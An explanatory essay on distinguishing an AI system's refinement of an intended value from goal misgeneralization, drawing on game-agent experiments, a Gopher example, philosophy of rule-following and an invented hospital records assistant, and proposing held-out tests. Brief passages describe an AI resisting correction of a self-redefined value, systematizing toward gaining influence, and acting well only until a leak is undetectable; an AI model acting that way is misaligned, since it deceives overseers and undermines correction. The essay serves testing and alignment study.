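# Telling refinement of an intended value from goal misgeneralization

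## The question and a running example

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a situation unlike its training but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding or correcting its behaviour on many cases, rather than by writing a goal into it directly. The resulting system has dispositions that did well on those cases, but other dispositions might have done equally well, and the difference shows only when the system meets something new.

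Developers want a system to carry a value into cases they never thought of, and the right application may look unlike anything in the training data. So when a system does something unexpected, it may be applying the intended value more accurately than its training cases required, or it may be following something else that happened to coincide with that value in training. People who test AI agents already face this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to tell an agent that reorders its priorities after receiving updated intelligence from one that is optimizing for a wrong interpretation of the intent behind its task.

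### Basic terms

The standard example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

Moving the coin produced a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets. "Move right" was a proxy, a feature or goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. In the training levels, moving right led to the coin, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

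Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail in new settings. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because most real tasks demand varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. A proxy may also be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features or is rewarded more often.

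Their formal definition says that a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Here $\tau$ is the agent's path through the environment, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over policies that optimize nothing.

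Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test of capability is whether the system could do the task well with little tuning compared to what learning it from scratch would take. By this test, an agent that ran past the coin because it could no longer recognise coins, and could not quickly learn to, would be incompetent at collecting coins. They use a deliberately minimal notion of a goal, in which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour, and any goal that would explain the behaviour seen so far is a candidate.

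Goal misgeneralization does not require a mistake in the developers' feedback. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer or user gives the system is itself an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. In the coin game, the reward was correct, since it was given only for the coin.

The intended value is what the developers wanted the system to care about, including what they would say about cases they had not considered. A refinement, in contrast to goal misgeneralization, is a new application of that value that follows from a better understanding of the value or of the facts it concerns. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on representing human values in AI systems and institutions, offers a similar idea about values themselves, that one value might count as an improvement on another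 if it addresses an error or omission in the other.

Refinement is easy to recognise when someone has stated the objective, because anyone can compare the agent's actions with it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent assigned to fix an authentication bug. Updating a related security library counts as refining the task, while optimizing unrelated database queries would be drift. When a system has learned its objective from training examples, the comparison is harder because we are unsure what the objective is.

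### Why behaviour changes in a new situation

An investigator must first exclude incompetence, because a system that has broken down gives little evidence about its goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could copy an expert partner who knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles, accumulating penalties. The agent remained competent only in the second case, so only there does it make sense to ask what goal it was pursuing.

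Where competence survives, there are four possible reasons for the change.

The system may have new beliefs about the facts, so that it predicts different results from its actions while its goal stays the same. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent with a learned transition model, which predicts how the world will change, and a separate learned reward model, which evaluates the predicted outcomes. New information can change the predictions without changing how the agent evaluates outcomes. They also point out that improving the transition model could make goal misgeneralization worse if the reward model is systematically biased, since the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal. So accurate new beliefs produce a refinement only when the system's goal is the intended one.

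Or the system may have a better grasp of the value. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that new situations can split what seemed in training to be a single concept, and gives transparency as an example. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means giving clear explanations of its reasoning. Once the system can produce fluent explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, an explanation can be clear without being truthful, and the training cases may never have distinguished clarity from truthfulness. The paper claims more broadly that no static encoding of values will fit the future contexts that AI systems themselves create. Even a weaker version of this claim implies that a system that always applied a value exactly as it did in training would sometimes apply it wrongly.

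A third possibility is that a proxy the system was already following has become visible. This can happen without any change inside the system. The researchers did not retrain the coin agent between the ordinary levels and the altered ones, and whatever led it to the right-hand wall in the altered levels had also led it there in the ordinary ones.

Finally, further training may have altered the goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on answers to opinion surveys, mixing the majority answers of two demographic groups in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. They then tested the models on questions that the training had not covered. On these questions too, the models' answers shifted towards the group that dominated the mixture, though less than on covered questions. A more drastic effect is emergent misalignment,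 in which training on one narrow task leads to misaligned behaviour on prompts far removed from it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a latent persona that the training strengthens, others to the intent implied by the training data, and others to the training process itself. Agents that learn by reward raise a similar problem, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes their behaviour in unfamiliar environments. If further training has changed a system's goal, tests from before the change are a poor guide to what the system pursues now.

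### The hospital records assistant

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to decide which patient records it may release to outside researchers. The developers wanted the assistant to protect patient privacy and trained it on records they had marked "withhold" or "release". Every record marked "withhold" contained a name, could be traced to a patient who had not consented, and listed a serious diagnosis. No record marked "release" had any of these features. By the end of training, the assistant sorted such records without error.

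After deployment, the assistant comes across a record of a rare, serious disease in a village of 300 people. The record doesn't name the patient, but the village is so small that a neighbour could probably work out who it is. The patient has not consented to the record's release, and the assistant withholds it.

| Record | Carries a name | Traceable to a patient who has not consented | Serious diagnosis | Decision |
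|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withhold |
| Released in training | No | No | No | Release |
| Village record | No | Yes | Yes | Withhold |

Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, of which training covered two. The village record adds one more, and it eliminates a candidate goal. If the assistant's whole goal were "withhold names", it would have released the record, because there was no name to withhold. (A mixed rule, such as "withhold anything with a name or a serious diagnosis", survives.)

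Two simple candidate goals remain. One is "prevent identification without consent". An assistant with this goal would withhold the village record because the disease and the place together point to one person. That would be a refinement, since names mattered in training because they identify people, and here the disease and the place do so instead. The other is "withhold serious diagnoses", which would lead to the same decision for a reason unrelated to identification. Seriousness would then be a proxy that matched the developers' labels perfectly in training and happens to match their wishes again in the village case.

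The decision is easy to defend. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises that a person can be identifiable even when nobody knows their name. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* gives the example of a nameless table of patients from the first week of COVID-19 admissions in part of South London. The only patient in their twenties might be singled out, since the disease was relatively rare among younger patients at that stage, and then linked to other sources such as news reports. American rules on health records set more specific criteria. Under one of the two routes to de-identification in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the holder of a record must remove names and nearly all geographic detail below the level of a state.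 The first three digits of a zip code may stay only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, so a record that pointed to a village of 300 would fail.

A privacy officer who reviewed the village decision would therefore probably approve it without learning which goal the assistant was following. Applying either formal definition of goal misgeneralization to this one record would not reveal the goal either. Langosco and colleagues look for low reward in the new environment, and Shah and colleagues look for behaviour that does not fit the intended goal. The assistant did what its developers would have wanted, so the decision would not count as a failure under either definition, even if the assistant's goal were "withhold serious diagnoses". The harm would come later, when the assistant released a traceable record of some minor but embarrassing complaint.

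Any of the four reasons for changed behaviour could explain the decision. The assistant may always have aimed to prevent identification, and only its information about the size of the village is new. It may have treated privacy as a matter of names, then come to understand it more broadly by reasoning about why names matter. The serious diagnosis may have triggered the decision, as it would have in training. Or the hospital may have retrained the assistant on complaints, so that it now withholds anything resembling a record that led to a complaint.

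### Evidence from inside the network

An investigator with access to the assistant's neural network can examine its internal computation as well as its decisions. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, such as the village record. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations, for instance whether a record is traceable to one person. An activation direction is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept or trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers have found such directions for character traits by comparing a model's activations under prompts that lead it to exhibit a trait with those under prompts that lead it to suppress the trait. The assistant's network may not contain a direction for either of the remaining candidate goals, because a goal in Shah and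 colleagues' sense is a description of behaviour and does not require any internal representation.

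## What makes a new application of a value a refinement

Before running a test, a tester needs to decide what would count as applying the value correctly, because otherwise almost any result can seem to support refinement. Suppose a tester gives the hospital assistant a nameless record of an embarrassing but minor complaint, from a village so small that a neighbour could identify the patient, and the assistant releases it. The tester could count this as a failure to protect privacy, but a defender of the assistant could reply that privacy exists to prevent harm, that a minor complaint does little harm, and that the assistant has therefore understood privacy better than its developers did. If the assistant had withheld the record, the same defender could have praised it for noticing the size of the village.

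A standard for refinement has to cover both the decision and the understanding behind it. Philosophers and alignment researchers have proposed standards for each, though often while working on other problems.

### What the developers would say

Under the most direct standard, a new decision refines the developers' value if it agrees with what they meant, or with what they would say once they knew the facts of the case. Their informed answer matters because a developer who glanced at the village record and saw no name might have marked it "release", but would probably change the label after learning that the disease is rare and that only 300 people live there. If the standard required agreement with their first labels, no system could improve on those labels.

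However, someone has to inform the developers, and the choice of information affects their answer. Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem in *Value generalisation theory of change*. An exact list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but meaningless to us, so people need summaries, and deciding what belongs in a summary is already a judgement about what matters. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that a highly capable AI might foresee how different ways of presenting a question would lead a person to different answers. If the assistant wrote the summary of the village record, it might dwell on how grave the disease is and barely mention the village. The developers would approve the decision, but the tester could not learn from their approval whether they cared about identification. So the tester should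 write the summary and try more than one version.

Agreement about the village record also can't distinguish between the two remaining candidate goals, so the tester can learn more by asking the developers about the goals themselves. They would presumably reject "withhold serious diagnoses" as a statement of what they meant, because a hospital that shares records for research wants researchers to learn about serious diseases. They would probably accept "prevent identification without consent", perhaps with some exceptions.

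### What they would endorse on reflection

Developers can misunderstand their own value. Before they thought about villages, the hospital's developers might have said that privacy means only withholding names. The political philosopher John Rawls described a way to correct such mistakes and called it reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Carlsmith says that philosophers usually give intuitions about cases substantial but limited weight, and also consider how simple and appealing a principle is. He thinks this resembles the problem of generalization in AI. Familiar cases are like training data, and philosophy is one way we decide how to extend a concept beyond them.

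In the hospital example, the developers would start with the principle "withhold names" and find that it allows the village record to be released. They judge that the record should stay private, so they revise the principle to "prevent identification without consent", which also explains why names mattered. But suppose the hospital has always let historians read the records of patients who died long ago. Those patients cannot consent, so the practice conflicts with the revised principle. The developers could end the practice or add an exception for the dead, and either change would make their principle and their judgements consistent again. Reflection can therefore overturn an earlier judgement, and it may have more than one acceptable outcome.

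A more ambitious standard is based on idealized values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed that a very powerful AI acting on behalf of everyone should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would converge. A tester could apply the idea on a smaller scale by asking what the hospital's developers would want privacy to cover if they had far more knowledge and time to think.

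Carlsmith has doubts about idealization in general. If a person's values were separate from the rest of the mind, we could add knowledge while holding the values fixed. But human beliefs, values and habits are tangled together, so the choice of idealization procedure partly determines the resulting values, and a bad procedure could produce almost any values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but would call it insight afterwards. It's unclear which of these judgments an idealized self should hold.

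The hospital's case has milder versions of the same problem. The developers might come to favour releasing the village record if they spent a year with scientists trying to cure the rare disease, but they might want to withhold much more than they do now if they spent it with patients whose illnesses had become village gossip. Either year would leave them better informed. A modest procedure is more useful than asking for even more reflection, which I don't think would avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose what the reflection involves.

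Before the test, the tester can write down who will reflect, what they will read, and how long they will have. The outcome may not be the only correct one, but the procedure would still catch an error like "privacy means withholding names".

### How the change came about

If brainwashing and insight can produce the same value, the difference between them may lie in the process. Nora Ammann takes this approach to human values in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence them. She wants AI systems to avoid causing illegitimate changes without preventing legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about. She sets aside whether the new value is better, because someone whose values have changed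 will also judge the change differently.

In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but only the man's change seems legitimate. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which covers how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this as a starting point and admits that it leaves unclear cases, such as someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept showing them videos about it.

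Self-determination is hard to apply to a trained AI system. Developers choose the system's data and rewards, so if outside control made a value illegitimate, the intended value would be as illegitimate as any proxy. An assistant that redefined privacy for itself and resisted correction would be highly self-determined but would have a poor claim to have refined its developers' value. The attention to process still applies, as does the importance of being able to stop and redirect that process, but for an AI system the developers should hold that power.

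A tester can also ask what the process depended on. Retraining on complaints, for instance, would have taught the assistant to withhold records with billing errors if people had complained about those. The resulting decisions might happen to protect privacy, but the retraining did not depend on privacy. If the assistant changed its decision because it learned the village's population, the change depended on a fact that directly affects how easily someone can be identified. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly distinguishes people who change their values after reconsidering what is important, in a way they would endorse on further reflection, from people whose values drift under pressure or manipulation.

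Even a good process can start from the wrong goal. An assistant with the proxy goal "withhold serious diagnoses" could study medicine under close supervision, form a more accurate idea of which diagnoses are serious, and so follow the proxy more accurately.

### Continuity with earlier decisions

Another possible standard is continuity, which requires the old verdicts to remain as special cases of a broader principle. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how this might happen when an agent learns to represent its values as examples of simpler values with a broader scope. Ngo compares this to physics, in which general relativity kept Newtonian mechanics as a special case. He suggests that when we systematize values, we balance simplicity against conservatism, meaning the preservation of our existing values and goals, whereas with beliefs we balance simplicity against fit with the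 data. People who extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle give up little. Utilitarians, who care primarily about maximizing welfare, gain a simpler theory but must accept conclusions that conflict with many moral intuitions.

The hospital assistant could systematize "withhold names" into "prevent identification without consent". Every verdict from training would stay the same, and the broader principle would also cover the village record.

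But "withhold serious diagnoses" is also consistent with every verdict from training, and it may be the simpler goal. Ngo argues that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. An assistant that has processed thousands of medical records may well have a concept of serious illness, but it may lack one for how easily a neighbour could work out a patient's identity.

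Ngo considers systematization the most plausible way for a highly general AI to acquire broad misaligned goals. A system that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to treat these as instances of gaining influence over humans. The same process could lead a system that values obedience and human morality to treat them as instances of doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting, which is much closer to the standard of reflection. Ngo also notes that a system can keep behaving well as a means to its new goal after it has stopped valuing good behaviour for its own sake, so an observer might see little change.

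This could happen in the hospital if training left the assistant with tendencies to protect patients and to satisfy the privacy officer, and the assistant systematized both as "avoid blame". It would still withhold the records marked "withhold", since releasing them would bring blame, and release the others, since refusing researchers for no reason would also bring blame. It would depart from the developers' wishes when a leak was unlikely to be discovered.

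An AI can also lose part of a value while its decisions remain continuous. Ngo describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. If an AI that values resources is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, it might end up valuing only money. Similarly, an assistant that did understand identification might be trained for a further year on records in which names were the only identifying detail. It could end up caring only about names, even though none of its decisions during that year would look out of place.

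A more demanding version of continuity requires the new principle to explain why the old verdicts were right, in terms that the developers accept. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes something like this for conflicts between values. Honesty and tact sometimes conflict, and respect for the other person might explain when and why each should take priority. In the hospital's conflict between privacy and research, "Prevent identification without consent" helps because researchers can have any record that nobody could trace, without reducing the patient's privacy. "Withhold serious diagnoses" makes the conflict worse, because it denies researchers some of the records they most need while releasing traceable records of minor complaints.

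### Extending a concept when its features come apart

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for what the village record does to the assistant's training categories. Most human concepts refer to collections of correlated features, and a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. The paper's main example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping because that was easy to observe and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Surgeons later learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

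The remedy they propose is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call it value extrapolation when the concept is critical to our values. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of having to extend the concept of mass when we learn that the world follows special relativity.

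This is a good definition of what a refinement should achieve. The village record has only some of the features that always went together in training, so the assistant has to apply privacy without the full set. But the definition does not identify which feature privacy depends on. Doctors could change the criterion for death from the heart to the brain because they had some idea of why a stopped heart had mattered. To learn why the "withhold" label mattered, the tester has to ask the developers.

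### Whether any generalization is the correct one

Critics of the term "goal misgeneralization" argue that it wrongly implies there was a natural, correct generalization that the system missed. The coin agent's rewards fitted either goal, so on this view it made no error about its data, and its developers merely disliked the result. One suggested replacement is "malgeneralization", which doesn't imply that any generalization is the correct one.

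The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this worry. He defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ has been both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before $t$. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to dismiss it, because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green".

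A similar rule for the hospital, "withhold traceable records until training ends, and serious diagnoses afterwards", would also fit every label. Goodman's answer was that we should extend "entrenched" predicates, the ones people have successfully used in past predictions. This gives us a reason to set aside the rule that switches when training ends. It helps less in choosing between the two candidate goals, because "serious diagnosis" is as ordinary a phrase as "traceable record".

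Goodman's puzzle is about what a learner should conclude from its data. Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein on rule-following, raised a similar puzzle about what a person means. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. We assume that by "plus" they mean addition, but they might mean "quus", an operation $\oplus$ for which $x \oplus y = x + y$ if both numbers are below 57, and $x \oplus y = 5$ otherwise. All their past answers fit both meanings. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer to 68 plus 57, given what they meant. Their dispositions don't settle this, because people are disposed to make mistakes and can only handle numbers up to a certain size.

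Kripke's puzzle casts doubt on the standard in the hospital example. Neither the developers' past labels nor the sentences they wrote about privacy establish that they meant "prevent identification without consent", because someone could interpret both in deviant ways. The response that Kripke found in Wittgenstein appeals to a community. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough and they accept correction when they slip. Developers, privacy officers and patients form such a community for privacy, since they correct one another and agree about many cases. Their agreement may not satisfy the sceptic, but a tester needs only enough of it to mark an answer as wrong.

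We can also answer the objection about the word "misgeneralization" by reading the word as relative to what the designer intended. A programmer who says her software did the wrong thing uses "wrong" in the same way, to mean that it didn't do what she planned. Langosco and colleagues' definition already refers to the intended reward.

A different reply is that learners are not neutral between generalizations. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, so some generalizations are natural for them. This is true, but it helps the critics as much as their opponents, because the generalization that is natural for a network may not be the one its developers wanted. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns to tell wolves on snow from foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets of pictures is that one is white and the other green, so the classifier may learn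 that and then fail when the animals appear in new habitats.

So the critics are right that the training data do not select the correct generalization. Refinement still differs from misgeneralization, but the difference depends on what the developers intended. Armstrong's position in *Value generalisation theory of change* is compatible with this. He writes that there may be no single formally best way to obtain reliably informed human feedback in complex situations, but that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. The same seems true of ways to extend privacy to new situations.

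The critics also make a point that matters more for testing. A system might have a slightly wrong concept of the intended value, or it might have no such concept, only a mixture of goals that happened to balance out during training. They compare the second possibility to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that contraception could distort. An assistant that combined an aversion to names with an aversion to complaints might perform perfectly in training without any concept of privacy. Its decision about the village record could be correct, but it could not be a refinement, because the assistant would have no such concept to refine.

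### When the developers' intention is indeterminate

If refinement depends on what the developers intended, the distinction between refinement and misgeneralization may not apply to cases their intention doesn't cover. Suppose a patient with a rare inherited disease consents to the release of her record under her name. Her sister has not consented, and anyone who knows the family could infer that the sister is at risk. It is unclear whether "prevent identification without consent" forbids the release, because the developers never considered whose consent they meant.

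The developers' intention can be determinate even for a case they never considered. If they all gave the same answer once they heard about the sister, that answer would be part of the intended value. The intention is indeterminate if informed developers disagree, or if a developer's answer depends on how the tester words the question.

Carlsmith thinks that many unfamiliar cases may have no objectively correct answer, even though we care how an AI handles them. One example he gives is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Value systems disagree about this, and so may different ways of extending the concepts within one value system. We might still prefer one way of extending them because it is ours, even if we can't say exactly what our way is. Carlsmith also accepts that people may differ in how they reflect, and he compares asking whose philosophy an AI should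 follow to asking whom it should be aligned with. In the hospital, patients might well answer the question about the sister differently from developers. Defining the intended value by reference to developers settles whose answer the tester is looking for, but it does not show that the developers' answer is better.

Carlsmith suggests that edge cases often matter less than ordinary ones. If we value life and find a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, there may be no answer to whether it is alive, and the features that make it a doubtful case may also make it less important to us. The sister's case is different because she could lose what privacy is supposed to protect. Carlsmith allows for such exceptions. His main example is manipulation, where he thinks we understand the boundary poorly and the stakes could be existential.

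A tester can handle such cases by questioning several developers separately and describing the case in more than one way. If their answers agree, the case can go into the test. If they split, neither releasing nor withholding the record is evidence of refinement or of misgeneralization, and the tester should not score that choice. The tester can still count it as a failure if the assistant releases the record with a note about the sister's risk, since every developer would object to that. Carlsmith points out that an AI that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask people. An assistant that referred the sister's case to the privacy officer would be responding sensibly to a gap in its developers' intentions.

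### What refinement predicts

For testing, the developers' informed answers are the best standard available, with a limited period of reflection to correct them. The other standards can supply evidence, but a system that follows a proxy may also have changed through a careful process and kept all its old verdicts. If the assistant has refined its developers' value, we should expect the following, which "withhold serious diagnoses" gives us no reason to expect:

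- The assistant withholds a traceable record of a minor complaint, and releases a record of a serious disease that nobody could trace.
- It releases the village record if the patient consents, or if the patient instead comes from a large city where many people have the disease.
- It continues to withhold the village record if the disease is equally rare but mild.
- When it departs from an old label, developers who learn the facts usually concede that the label was a mistake.
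- As it gains information about who could identify a patient, its decisions move closer to the developers' informed answers.
- It hesitates over cases that also divide the developers, such as the sister's, and does not hesitate merely because a diagnosis is of borderline seriousness.

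## Held-out situations in which the candidate goals disagree

Both remaining candidate goals lead to "withhold" on the village record, so it couldn't separate them. A tester needs records on which they lead to different decisions, and the training data contained none. Such records are held-out situations: test situations of a kind deliberately kept out of training. The system can't have memorised the right answers to them, so its decisions depend on how it extends what it learned.

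Building a test from them takes five steps:

1. List the candidate goals that fit everything the system has done so far, including the intended one.
2. Find the features that always occurred together in training, since the system could have relied on any of them.
3. Build situations in which those features come apart, so that the candidates predict different decisions.
4. Confirm that the system is able to pursue the intended goal in those situations.
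5. Run the system and compare its decisions with predictions written down beforehand for each candidate.

### The test for the records assistant

The table lists all eight combinations of the three features that occurred together in the hospital's training data, and the decision each remaining candidate goal predicts for each combination.

| Record | Name | Traceable, no consent | Serious | "Prevent identification without consent" | "Withhold serious diagnoses" |
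|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withhold | Withhold |
| Released in training | No | No | No | Release | Release |
| Village record | No | Yes | Yes | Withhold | Withhold |
| Named patient, minor complaint, no consent | Yes | Yes | No | Withhold | Release |
| Nameless patient, minor complaint, tiny village, no consent | No | Yes | No | Withhold | Release |
| Named patient, serious illness, consented | Yes | No | Yes | Release | Withhold |
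| Nameless patient, common serious illness, large city | No | No | Yes | Release | Withhold |
| Named patient, minor complaint, consented | Yes | No | No | Release | Release |

The candidates disagree about four of the six combinations that training left out. One of these four records would be enough to separate the two simple goals, but not to rule out mixtures of them. For example, the rule "withhold anything with a name or a serious diagnosis" also withholds the named patient's minor complaint, so only the other three records can reveal it. A rule based only on these three features makes one of two decisions for each of eight combinations, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Training leaves $2^6 = 64$ of them, the village record leaves 32, and the four records on which the candidates disagree leave two. Those two rules differ only on the named patient who consented to the release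 of a minor complaint. That record is worth including too, even though both simple goals would release it.

The tester should use several records for each combination, because an assistant's decision may depend on wording or on some irrelevant detail.

The check on ability matters most when the assistant gets something wrong. If it releases the nameless complaint from the tiny village, it may not care whether the patient can be identified, or it may not have realised that a neighbour could recognise them. The tester can ask it separately how many people live there and who could work out the patient's identity. If it answers correctly and still releases the record, ignorance is a poor explanation. The tester could also adapt the provisional test of capability that Shah and colleagues use, by giving a copy of the assistant a few corrected examples and seeing whether it quickly learns to sort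 the rest. The tester should use a copy because the corrections might change the goal being tested.

### Experiments with games and language models

Researchers have run tests like this mostly on game-playing agents, because they can generate thousands of levels and know exactly what the reward is. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay next to the right-hand wall. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, but an agent trying to move right would still behave the same way as one trying to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

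The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to these values. The two components had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end of the level touched the coin more often than that, which suggests that they were slightly attracted to coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents and found that the agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

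Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments in mazes. In one, the agent was a mouse that always found its cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In the other, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out runs in which the red line blocked its way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted yellow things or lines, and the training reward was consistent with both.

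The fourth environment, Keys and Chests, had a proxy that was useful for the intended goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, and it sometimes tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

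Running an agent for longer can create a situation that separates two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that hit them. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this.

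"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" reports an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question". A tester who only made the expressions more complicated could easily miss this.

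These experiments also tested how much variety in training prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions in every level. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the mouse stopped using location as a proxy, so there is probably no percentage that is enough in every environment.

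If developers fix a problem this way, they lose part of their test. After the hospital trains its assistant on traceable records of minor complaints, seeing the assistant withhold another such record is much weaker evidence that it understands privacy.

### Finding candidates that nobody listed

In all of these experiments, someone had to think of the proxy first. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a way to generate candidates automatically. In one of its examples, many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show a thin drain that doctors have inserted to treat it. A classifier trained on these images may learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

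Their method, DivDis, trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads. All the heads learn to give the correct labels on the training data, but they also learn to differ on a separate set of unlabelled cases. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i (E_i + b\,B_i) + a \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}.$$

Here $E_i$ penalizes head $i$ for wrong answers on the labelled data. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled cases, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. $B_i$ penalizes head $i$ for giving the same answer to everything, and the weights $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms. The method penalizes mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree completely while using the same feature.

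Next, someone labels the few cases on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds in which every waterbird in the labelled data appeared over water and every landbird over land. On whichever combination of bird and background each classifier found hardest, DivDis was 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of independently trained classifiers. On a task that paired pictures of digits with pictures of vehicles, one label was enough to choose the better head.

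The hospital could train such heads on its original labels and use its archive as the unlabelled set. One head might track traceability, another the diagnosis, and another something the tester had overlooked, such as the length of the record. The heads would give the tester candidate rules and a list of records on which those rules disagree. The assistant would still have to sort those records, because the heads would be new classifiers and wouldn't show which rule the assistant follows.

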